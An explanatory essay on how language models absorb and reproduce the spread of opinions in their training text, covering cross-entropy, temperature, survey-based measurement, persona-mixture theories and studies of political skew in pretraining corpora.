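# What language models learn about the spread of views in their training text, and how prompts select among them

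## Training text, models and ways to measure a spread of views

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns probabilities to what could come next. The models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn to do this from a training corpus, a collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code that can contain trillions of words. Millions of people wrote that text, and they disagree about subjects such as gun laws and God, and some of them make mistakes about their subject. A model trained on their writing learns something about how their views and errors are distributed. How much of that distribution appears in the model's output depends on what the training rewards, which text enters the corpus, and how researchers measure the model's opinions.

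### Predicting the next token

A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far (the context), the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The food was", the tokens "delicious", "expensive" and "bland" might each get a sizeable probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, so a model with accurate next-token probabilities also has accurate probabilities for long texts, as *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) points out.

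Training compares each prediction with the token that follows. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The average penalty over the corpus is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it.

Suppose that one context occurs 100 times in the corpus, and that "yes" follows 60 times and "no" 40 times. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 does well on the 60 cases and very badly on the other 40, for an average loss of 0.98. An even split costs 0.69. The lowest possible loss, 0.67, comes at exactly 0.6. The general version takes one line, with p\* for the corpus frequencies after a given context and p for the model's probabilities:

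−Σ p\*(w) log p(w) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

The sum runs over all tokens w. H(p\*), the entropy of the corpus frequencies, does not depend on the model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between p and p\* and equals zero only when they are identical. So the ideal predictor reproduces the frequencies of its corpus. Frequency matching means giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant training text.

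Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, state this result as a proposition and add that no real model reaches the ideal, because optimisation, data and model capacity are all limited. For opinions, a more important limit is that the proposition covers only contexts that occur in the corpus. A survey question with lettered options, addressed to an imagined Republican of 70, may never have occurred there in that form. The model then has to extrapolate from similar contexts, and the mathematics does not determine which contexts count as similar.

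### Base models, post-trained models and temperature

A base model is a model trained only to predict the next token of its corpus. It may continue a user's question with an answer or with more questions, since both patterns occur in ordinary text. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which also published the training data. The institute pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and question-answering, and then added a stage with long documents. These three stages used next-token prediction and produced the base models. Post-training used example responses, then pairs of better and worse responses, then reinforcement learning, in which the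 model receives a reward for a good answer.

Training a model only to maximize reward does not encourage it to preserve a 60/40 split between two answers. If the 60% answer receives a slightly higher reward, giving it every time maximizes the total, unless the developer adds a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The guarantee about corpus frequencies therefore applies only to base models.

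The label "base" still needs care, because the corpus of a current base model can contain a good deal of assistant-like text. The Olmo team, for example, deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the second stage. The companies with the strongest models also do not release the base versions. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their post-trained counterparts on survey questions. They had to use open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and they say they do not know whether their results hold for the strongest models.

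One more setting affects what a user sees. To write text, the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a number called the temperature, T, reshapes these probabilities before the draw. It raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

At a temperature of T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. A 60/40 split between two answers becomes about 69/31 at T = 0.5 and about 55/45 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the likelier answer. A model that matches its corpus perfectly can therefore still produce the same view for every user. Temperature never changes which token is most likely, and it acts on one token at a time, so its effect on the balance between whole paragraphs is harder to work out than the formula suggests.

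### The population, the writers and the corpus

"The balance of opinion" can refer to views in the population, among the people who write, or in the corpus after copying, filtering and weighting.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 500 support a new road and 500 oppose it. One hundred supporters and fifty opponents each publish a page about it, so support is 50% in the town but 67% among the writers. Other sites then copy each opposing page twice, and a crawler collects 100 supporting pages and 150 opposing ones. Support in the corpus is therefore 40%. A model that gives "support" a probability of 0.4 matches its corpus exactly but underestimates support among both the writers and the townspeople.

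Real corpora go through several such steps. The Olmo team started from a pool of about 9 trillion cleaned tokens, removed duplicates, and drew a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, repeating some documents they rated as high quality. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that web crawls lean heavily towards English and towards certain kinds of site, such as wikis, news and blogs. It also describes a common filter that fits a simple statistical model to reference text and drops pages to which the model assigns too low a probability. This filter keeps pages that resemble the reference text and tends to remove minority dialects.

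*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) argued that using Wikipedia, books and newswire as the standard of quality, as many filters do, is a judgement about whose language belongs in the corpus. Pages that pass tend to resemble the writing of wealthier and more educated groups, and the filters' scores do not track truthfulness, as *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, notes. It is hard to say how far this shifts the opinions in the corpus, because crawled pages rarely carry reliable information about their authors. To get round this problem, *AboutMe* (2024) used websites on which people describe themselves. It ran ten filters from earlier model-building work over these sites and found that the model-based quality filters removed text from different occupations at different rates. This does not measure the effect on opinions, but a skew in opinions is likely wherever they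 are correlated with occupation.

Most studies of opinion in models compare the output with the population, because that is what surveys measure. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) established this approach in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, using 1,498 questions from the American Trends Panel of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They weighted the respondents to correct for sampling bias, a correction that a web corpus lacks. A gap between a model and such a survey may equally mean that the model failed to learn its corpus or that it learned a corpus unlike the public. The gap is harder to interpret when the survey and the training text come from different years. Grief-Albert and colleagues used answers that Pew collected in 2019, while their models' training text ran to 2024 or 2025.

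### Disagreement and ignorance

A model may answer "yes" 60% of the time because 60% of the relevant writers say yes, or because the question has one right answer and the model is uncertain which it is.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Kalai's birthday, gave three wrong dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The answers varied because the model lacked information, not because writers disagreed about the date. The corpus contained too little about it, and birthdays follow no pattern from which a model could work one out. According to the paper's analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

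Cross-entropy loss produces a spread of answers both when a model is unsure of a fact and when writers disagree. A model that can narrow a fact down only to odds of 60 to 40 minimises its loss by giving those odds, just as it does when writers divide 60 to 40. The output alone therefore doesn't show which case applies. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, treat the spread as confidence. They sample many answers to a factual question, group the ones that mean the same, and check whether the largest group is right about 70% of the time when it holds 70% of the answers. Treating the spread as confidence makes sense for a question about the capital of France, but a question about whether the death penalty is right has no correct answer to check against, so a reader would take the same 70% as a share of opinion.

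Statisticians call uncertainty *epistemic* if more information would reduce it and *aleatoric* if it comes from variation that no further data would remove (*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, 2025). Not knowing someone's birthday is epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty from disagreement among writers is aleatoric as long as the prompt leaves open who is writing, and it shrinks once the prompt reveals this. However, definitions of the terms vary. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the distinction, considers a predictor that has narrowed the chance of an event to either 0 or 1 but cannot determine which. Its epistemic uncertainty is at a maximum under one definition, because the two remaining hypotheses disagree completely, but close to a minimum under another, because only two hypotheses remain.

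Disagreement among people can be hard to distinguish from a model's own uncertainty. When asked how people in a thinly documented country divide on a question, a model may produce something near 50/50 because they do divide evenly or because it has little information about them. Later experiments try to separate these causes. The share of people who hold an opinion also doesn't show how strongly they hold it. A group that splits 60/40 can consist entirely of people who are sure of their views. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) distinguishes a model's uncertainty from the certainty that people express.

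### Reading an opinion distribution from a model

Researchers have three main ways of getting a distribution of opinion out of a model.

**Token probabilities.** The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records the probability of each option letter as the next token. Santurkar and colleagues drop the option to refuse, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and treat the result as the model's opinion distribution. The method takes little compute and has no sampling error, but a letter's probability also depends on the option's position in the list.

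In **repeated sampling**, the researcher asks the model the same question many times and counts the answers. If the answer is a single letter and the temperature is 1, the share of each answer approaches its token probability as the number of samples grows. Free-text answers can give a different distribution, because a question without options is a different context. Grief-Albert and colleagues use free text to escape the effect of option order. They draw 100 answers per question as if from individual respondents, which they call *emulation*, and a second language model assigns each answer to a survey option. This step adds error: the second model and a human annotator agreed on 74% of a test sample. The measured shares also vary by chance. With 100 draws, a true share of 60% will usually be measured as between 50% and 70%.

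**Asking for percentages.** The researcher asks the model what share of some population would choose each option, and the model writes the percentages. Grief-Albert and colleagues call this *estimation*. The model generates these percentages as text, so the "60%" it writes need not equal the probability that it would answer "yes" itself. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) prompted three models to predict the views of particular groups on questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the answer with the highest token probability.

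Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, show that the methods can give very different results even when the prompt states the correct probabilities. They told the model a coin's bias and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities of the tokens "H" and "T" should have matched the stated bias, but they were well off. The model came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages. The models in their opinion benchmark were all post-trained, so the benchmark's poor scores for token probabilities can't be assumed to apply to base models.

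### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Comparing a model with a survey takes a measure of distance. Total variation distance is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. To compute it, take the difference between the two distributions on each option, ignore the signs, add up and halve:

TV = ½ Σ_i |H(i) − M(i)|

Here H(i) is the share of people who choose option i and M(i) is the model's share. Wasserstein distance also counts how far the probability has to travel along an ordered scale. It adds up the absolute differences between the running totals:

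W = Σ_i |(H(1) + … + H(i)) − (M(1) + … + M(i))|

with i running from the first option to the last but one. Suppose that people divide 50/30/20 over "agree", "neutral" and "disagree":

| Model's answers | What moved | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40/40/20 | 10% by one step | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 40/30/30 | 10% by two steps | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Santurkar and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance because it takes into account how far apart the answers are. If everyone surveyed answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to the survey result than one that always answers "not at all", yet total variation distance is 1 for both. They assume that neighbouring options are equally far apart, which survey wording does not guarantee.

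The choice of distance measure can change the result. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared their base models, in emulation, with a flat guess that gives every option the same share. The models beat the flat guess in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 of 21 by total variation. They were often right about the region of the scale but wrong about the option within it.

A raw distance is hard to interpret without reference points of this kind. In the benchmark of Meister and colleagues, the flat guess had an average total variation distance of 0.363 from the human answers, and even 30 random draws from the human answers had a distance of 0.115. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 0.229 by stated percentages, clearly better than the flat guess, but 0.550 by token probabilities, clearly worse. A good score can also mislead. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and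 regions by how closely one post-trained Olmo model's stated percentages matched their answers. Mongolia came second, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers are spread almost evenly over the options, and a model that hedges by spreading its percentages will score well on any population like that.

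## How predicting text teaches a model to infer who is writing

A model has to extrapolate from similar passages when a prompt never occurs in its training text. According to an influential theory, two passages are similar when the same kind of person is likely to have written them. On this theory, the words of a prompt are evidence about who wrote it, and the model's prediction blends what the likely writers would say next.

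### A weighted sum over writers

Let c stand for a type of writer. On this theory, the probability of a continuation is

p(next | prompt) = Σ_c p(next | c) p(c | prompt)

The first factor is how often writers of type c would continue this way. (Strictly, it also depends on the prompt, since someone who has just asked a question goes on differently from someone who has just answered one.) The second factor is the probability that the prompt came from a writer of type c, and it follows from Bayes' rule:

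p(c | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | c) p(c)

Here the prior, p(c), is the share of the training text written by writers of type c. The likelihood, p(prompt | c), is how likely a writer of that type would be to produce the prompt.

Suppose that group A wrote 70% of the text on a subject and agrees with a claim 90% of the time, while group B wrote the other 30% and agrees 20% of the time. With no clue about the writer, the model should agree with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If the prompt includes a phrase that B uses ten times as often as A, the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.7 and 3, which rescale to 0.19 and 0.81. The probability of agreement falls to 0.19 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.2, or about 0.33.

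The phrase need not mention the claim. It could be a regional spelling or a bit of jargon, as long as B uses it more often than A does. A second, independent phrase of the same strength lowers agreement to 22%, but more such phrases cannot bring it below 20%, because B agrees 20% of the time. The same model therefore gives 69%, 33% or 22% depending on the prompt, and each figure matches the corpus for that prompt.

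A model can learn this without labels for the writers. Suppose that every document in the example answers two claims, that each group's rate of agreement is the same for both, and that a writer's two answers are unrelated within each group. A model that ignores the first answer gives "agree" a probability of 69% for the second, and its average loss on the second answer is 0.62. A model that uses the first answer as a clue to who is writing gives 84% after an "agree" and 36% after a "disagree", and its average loss is 0.51. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the model that uses the clue. The first answer helps only because the same person wrote both, so shuffling the corpus's sentences across documents would remove the gain.

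In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) write the same sum as an integral over an author's hidden state, which includes emotions, beliefs and goals. They call base models "persona mixture models". A persona here is the set of traits (views, knowledge, skill, style) with which a model writes a given text.

Their first test of the idea uses human conversations. If a model has learned the distribution of human replies, then real replies should be about as probable under the model, per token, as replies it generates itself. This was nearly true of the base models, but the post-trained versions assigned far higher probability to their own replies than to the human ones. The base models' result is consistent with frequency matching, but it is weak evidence that they infer who is writing. A useless model that gave every token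 the same probability would also assign equal per-token probability to human text and its own, and a good predictor could reach parity without inferring who is speaking.

### Artificial corpora with known writers

No one can list the types of writer in a real corpus and check whether a model has found them, so researchers have built small artificial corpora with types they chose themselves.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an imaginary encyclopedia whose authors disagree about the facts. A third of them believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a different set B, and the remaining third, called O-type, believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, who writes only what they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small language model on them without any information about authorship.

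The articles the model generated contradicted one another, as the originals did, but each tended to be internally consistent. 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an O author, so the output roughly kept the committee's proportions. Andreas also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). The probe identified the type of author with 98% accuracy five tokens into an article. When he started the model from the average internal state for A articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise. The internal state therefore influenced what the model wrote, which the probe's accuracy alone could not have shown.

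Andreas argues that real models do something similar, but less reliably. If a model has written "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then samples the word "sentient" by chance, it must then predict what else someone who believes this would say, although few such people contributed to the corpus. His samples from a 2022 version of GPT-3 show that a model can fail to keep an author's beliefs consistent. In one, the narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, and two sentences later recalls that her mother always made it for her as a child.

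Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave the mathematical version of the theory slightly earlier, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In in-context learning, a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt while its parameters stay fixed. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish". They argue that the model has already learned from its corpus what short biographies look like, and the examples only raise the probability that this is one. They call the hidden variable a concept. It belongs to a whole document, as a writer does, and the sum over concepts has the same form as the sum over writers.

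According to the theorem, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one changes as exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples and r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If each example is half as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one, ten examples cut the wrong concept's relative weight by a factor of about a thousand. In the limit of many examples, only the right concept has any weight, and the model's most probable answer is the correct one.

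The difficulty in the proof is that a list of examples makes an odd document. Real biographies go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and hardly ever from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Each of these unnatural joins adds some misleading evidence. The theorem requires the useful evidence within each example to outweigh it, which is easier with longer examples. It also assumes that

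- the model has fitted its training distribution exactly;
- the prompt's concept was among those in training, and every concept had some prior probability;
- the separator between examples (a line break, say) is not much likelier under one concept than another, and the prompt starts each example in roughly the way the corpus would;
- no step in the prompt is impossible under the right concept.

The theorem is also of limited use for questions about the spread of views, because it concerns only the single most probable answer. A model could satisfy it and still give the less popular answers the wrong shares.

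To test whether trained models behave like the ideal one, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, totaling about 10 million tokens, from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each step. They trained transformers (the architecture of nearly all current language models) and LSTMs (an older kind of network) on these documents. Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples in the prompt, as the theory predicts.

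They then removed parts of the set-up. A transformer trained on only one concept gained nothing from additional examples. Training on random transitions also failed, even though such data contain every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. The model needed documents that differed from one another but were each internally consistent. It also failed on prompts from five concepts absent from training.

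Some of the results fall outside the theory or contradict it. The order of four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, whereas an ideal calculation that treats the examples as independent would ignore their order. The ideal calculation for a hidden Markov model may depend on order somewhat, because the joins between examples depend on what precedes them. In one setting, the model did worse with a few examples than with none. Models that predicted text about equally well could also differ in how well they used the prompt. The theory describes a perfect predictor, and two imperfect models fell short of that in different ways. With the smallest vocabulary, a 12-layer transformer and an LSTM reached almost the same loss on unseen text, 1.33 and 1.35, but with 64 examples the transformer got 81% of answers right and the LSTM 96%.

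Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, drop the assumptions of infinitely many examples and perfect training, and allow a much wider class of mixtures. They prove that the number of examples needed grows only polynomially as the required accuracy and certainty increase. In their analysis, the prompt reweights the prior over tasks that the model learned in training, so the model identifies the task more than it learns it. They cite experiments by others in which giving the examples random labels hardly reduced performance.

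Their proof assumes that every task makes up at least some minimum share of the corpus, because rarer tasks take more evidence to identify. The same is true of groups of writers. If a group wrote one document in a thousand, the odds that a given document is theirs start at 1 to 999. Three independent phrases, each ten times as likely in that group's writing as in everyone else's, raise those odds only to about even. A short prompt may therefore not be enough to bring out a rare viewpoint, even if the model has learned it well.

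### Characters and the simulator

The same idea reached a wider audience after writers in online forums on AI safety began, in 2022, to call a language model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. A simulation can contain a hungry wolf without itself being hungry, and in the same way a model can produce the words of a zealot without being one. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) combined these terms with the more familiar notion of role play. In that paper, the simulator is the base model together with the software that samples from it.

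Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's role play is closer to improvised theatre than to acting a part studied beforehand, and they illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object usually doesn't settle on one, as a person would. It gives answers that agree with its earlier ones, and each answer narrows the set of possible objects. If the player gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one. If the player then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the answers equally well. They note that a system that first writes its choice into a hidden monologue would be an exception. They describe the characters in a conversation in the same way, as a distribution over possible characters that narrows as the text grows.

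In the example with two groups, the model begins with a 70% probability that the writer belongs to A. Once it has randomly drawn the answer "agree", that word becomes part of the context and serves as evidence about who is writing, so the formula raises the probability of A to 91%. A survey that asks one question in each of a hundred fresh conversations will therefore sample the whole mixture, while one that asks a hundred questions in a single conversation will mostly sample one character, whichever the first few answers happened to suggest.

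A base model therefore has no opinion of its own for a survey to find. Shanahan and colleagues deny that it has any "true authentic voice". Andreas similarly argues that if the writers in a corpus disagree about a proposition, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a view on it, although the individual writers it models in context may. The persona selection model extends this account to assistants. On this view, post-training produces an assistant by selecting one character from the many in the corpus.

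Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether a model represents its characters internally. They offer a good way of talking about behaviour, but it isn't quantitative, so we can't use it to predict whether a model needs three sentences from a cynic or thirty to start writing as a cynic.

### How evidence from a prompt adds up

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) try to supply those numbers in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They work with the odds of a persona, which are its probability divided by the probability of everything else. In the earlier example, the odds of group B were 3 to 7, and the phrase multiplied them by ten. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum: −0.85 + 2.30 = 1.45, which corresponds to the 81% found above.

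Their equation for the log-odds has three terms:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

The first term, b, is the starting point before the prompt contains any examples. N is the number of examples in which someone answers as the persona would, and γ and α determine how quickly their evidence builds up. The last term is for steering, which is adding a direction to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues found the direction by averaging the activations for text that fits the persona and subtracting the average for contrasting text. The steering strength is m, and a is the effect per unit of strength.

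The probability is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)). This function is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so the equation predicts an S-shaped curve. The table uses invented values (b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5) and a steering term of 0 or 1.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the persona's answer, no steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5% |
| 4 | 12% | 27% |
| 16 | 50% | 73% |
| 36 | 88% | 95% |
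| 64 | 98% | 99% |

Steering adds the same amount to the log-odds in every row, but it changes the probability by 23 points in the middle of the table and by very little at the top and bottom. It also lowers the halfway point from 16 examples to 9. On this account, a prompt that appears to do nothing may have brought the model close to the steep part of the curve, where one more sentence changes the probability a lot.

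The experiment used five personas from an existing collection. Three represent personality traits (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism), and two represent a form of moral nihilism, one of which believes that life has no meaning. Each persona came with 1,000 statements, and the model was asked whether each was something it would say. The persona's answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model could not succeed by always agreeing. Each prompt contained between 0 and 128 questions with the persona's answers, followed by a new question, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to the persona's answer to the new question. They repeated this at many strengths of steering.

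With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, the answers followed S-shaped curves. Steering towards the persona moved the curves to the left, so fewer examples were needed, and steering away from it moved them to the right. The team fitted the equation to part of the data and used it to predict the rest. The predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at r = 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The equation also predicted the number of examples at which the persona overtakes the alternative (r = 0.97). Results were similar for comparable models from Alibaba and Google, and for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which needed only a few examples. The fit was looser (r = 0.87) for traits that the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

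The impressive figure of 0.98 comes from holding out strengths of steering, so the researchers could predict a persona's answers at one strength from its answers at weaker and stronger settings. This tests interpolation along a smooth curve and does not show that the equation would predict a persona it had never been fitted to. They also fitted averages over many prompts and report that the equation describes these better than the raw data, so an individual prompt can depart from the curve.

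The models were also post-trained, so the starting point b reflects whatever post-training did to discourage them from writing like nihilists and narcissists. It does not measure the share of the corpus that such people wrote.

The exponent in the evidence term is a more serious problem for the theory. If the examples are independent given the persona, Bayes' rule makes their evidence grow in proportion to N, so sixteen examples should count four times as much as four. In the models they count for less. With the invented α of 0.5, sixteen examples count only twice as much as four. Bigelow and colleagues included the exponent because earlier experiments had found this kind of slowdown, not because it follows from Bayes' rule.

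The discount is defensible because successive sentences by one person overlap a great deal in ordinary text. The tenth complaint about the government, for example, reveals less about the writer than the first. A model that has learned this from its corpus would be right to give repeated evidence less weight, even in an experiment where the examples are independent draws. But the fitted curves cannot show whether this causes the discount, since they would look the same if the model were simply bad at using long prompts.

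The distinction between evidence and prior is also less firm than it sounds, because the two are added together and an observer who sees only the total cannot tell them apart. Bigelow and colleagues call steering a changed prior because its effect is the same whatever the prompt contains, but one could equally call it a fixed amount of extra evidence. Their more substantial finding is that the effects of steering and of the prompt add, within limits. With very strong steering, the effects stop adding and the answers drift towards 50/50. In one model they tested, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

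### Separate writers or shared parts

None of this shows that a model contains a store of writers. The clearest reason for doubt comes from Bigelow and colleagues, who also tested the equation on a task without any persona, in which the model labeled the sentiment of financial news with the usual labels swapped around. The curves had the same shape, and the correlation on held-out data was 0.96. Since the equation fits both a narcissist and a permutation of three labels, it describes how a model switches from one pattern of answers to another, but it can't be used to tell whether the pattern is a person.

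The sum over writers also doesn't specify how a model stores what it has learned about them. A model might keep a separate record of the views, knowledge and style of each type of writer, and use the prompt to select the relevant records. Or it might store traits such as political leaning, expertise and mood once each, and combine them to represent each writer. With enough records or enough traits, both designs can produce the same probabilities for every kind of writer in the corpus.

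Sharing traits across writers takes far less capacity than storing separate records. Twenty traits that are either present or absent can be combined in about a million ways. A model with separate records needs one for every combination that matters, while a model that shares traits needs only the twenty traits and some information about which tend to occur together. Since millions of people wrote the corpus and the model has a limited number of parameters, it would be surprising if it relied only on separate records, though training doesn't always find the efficient solution.

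The designs behave differently when a prompt combines traits that no writer in the corpus combines. Suppose the prompt is by a beekeeper who writes in legal Latin and rejects the germ theory of disease. A model with separate records has to average over beekeepers, lawyers and germ sceptics. Once it has written a few words that suit the lawyer best, the lawyer's record gains weight and the beekeeper's begins to lose it. A model with shared parts can keep all three traits for as long as the text requires.

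The evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from small models. The transformers that Xie and colleagues trained failed on concepts they had not seen, as we would expect if they had stored each concept separately. But they were trained on only five concepts, and training on so few does little to make a model break concepts down into reusable parts. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model that learned a text's form separately from its meaning could handle some new concepts by combining a known form and a known meaning that it had not seen together.

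Andreas recounts an older experiment that suggests the opposite. In 2017, Radford and others trained an LSTM on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. The value of a single neuron predicted whether a review's rating was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. When the researchers held that neuron at its highest or lowest value, the model wrote praise or complaints accordingly, sometimes while keeping to the same topic, such as a pair of trousers. The model had evidently learned the attitude as something that applies to any product, rather than separately for each one. But sentiment is about the simplest trait a writer can have, and a political outlook may not be as easy to separate from its topic.

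Bigelow and colleagues' steering directions are consistent with either design. One direction changes the model's answers to hundreds of statements, which could mean that the model has a general trait, such as callousness, or that the direction points to a stored character who has that trait among others.

According to Kang and colleagues, a few demographic traits leave most of a person undetermined. If a prompt describes a retired nurse from Ohio, she may be religious in one run and an atheist in the next. Kang and colleagues don't consider this an error, because the two runs have drawn different people from the group that fits the description. A long life story in the prompt narrows that group closer to one individual. None of this shows whether the model represents a million separate nurses or fills in a handful of traits as it writes, since either could produce the same behavior.

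A better test would change the model's internal representation of one of the writer's traits and check whether its guesses about other traits change. Some change is expected because traits are correlated among real writers. A model that changes its guess about someone's religion after a change in their politics may only be using correlations it learned from the corpus. A change larger than those correlations justify would be more informative. Such a test requires a way to find individual traits in the model's activations, where researchers have looked for directions that correspond to political views and to truth.

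## How closely outputs follow the balance of views in the corpus

Andreas trained a small model on a made-up encyclopedia with three types of author, and the model's output roughly reproduced the share of each type. Real corpora are harder to check because researchers have to measure the views in both the training text and the output, and most companies don't publish their training text. The few studies that measure both find that models lean the same way as their corpora on most political issues, but none shows that a 60/40 split in the corpus produces a 60/40 split in the answers.

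In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) searched pretraining corpora for documents with terms related to 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. They judged the documents' political leaning and compared the model's answers with the documents and with public surveys. The model's stances correlated strongly with those in the documents.

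In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) widened the comparison to eight policy issues and three model families whose corpora do not overlap. The families are Olmo 3, Falcon 2 (from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi) and Pythia, an older set of research models trained on a collection called the Pile.

### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

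The team drew 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, the main pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, and 200,000 from most of the other datasets. They used reservoir sampling, which gives every document the same chance of selection in a single pass through the data. They excluded each corpus's code and mathematics sections and any documents not in English.

Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Their instructions were to consider partisan vocabulary ("death tax" or "estate tax"), agreement with party positions, and what the document emphasised or omitted. If one model labelled a document neutral and the other did not, the non-neutral label was used. If one labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, Gemma's label was used.

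| Training text | Model and stage | Left | Right | Left/right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, second stage | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example responses | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Better and worse responses | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

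About 19 in 20 pretraining documents were neutral, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones among the rest in every dataset. Both groups covered the federal government, climate policy and China, but renewable energy and minority rights were more prominent in the left-leaning documents, and taxation, gun laws and Christianity in the right-leaning ones.

The samples are so large that chance hardly affects the ratios. For Dolma 3, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.73 to 1.82. But the ratios compare numbers of documents, whereas the training loss is computed over tokens, so a long essay affects the model more than a short post does. If documents on one side tend to be longer, the balance the model learns from will differ from the one in the table.

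### Whether the classifier could have produced the skew

A biased classifier could produce a skew like this from a balanced corpus. Ceron and colleagues tested theirs on 2,923 news articles that people had already labelled, and it identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On 145 partisan documents from Olmo's training text, it identified 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones. Because it missed a larger share of the left-leaning texts both times, they suggest they may have underestimated the left's share of the corpus. A classifier with a left-leaning bias might well make this mistake, because it would label text with left-leaning assumptions as neutral.

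Errors on neutral documents are more worrying because there are so many of them. In Dolma 3, the gap between left and right is 1.67% of all documents. If the two sides were really equal, the classifier could produce the whole gap by labelling just 1.75% of neutral documents as left-leaning. In the news test, it labelled 14% of neutral articles as partisan. Its error rate on the corpus must be far lower, since it labelled only 6% of Dolma 3 as partisan, and much of the rest is casual conversation, cancer research or sports reports. But the test on Olmo's own documents included no neutral ones, so it can't show whether the rate is below 1.75%, or whether the classifier mislabels more neutral documents as left or as right.

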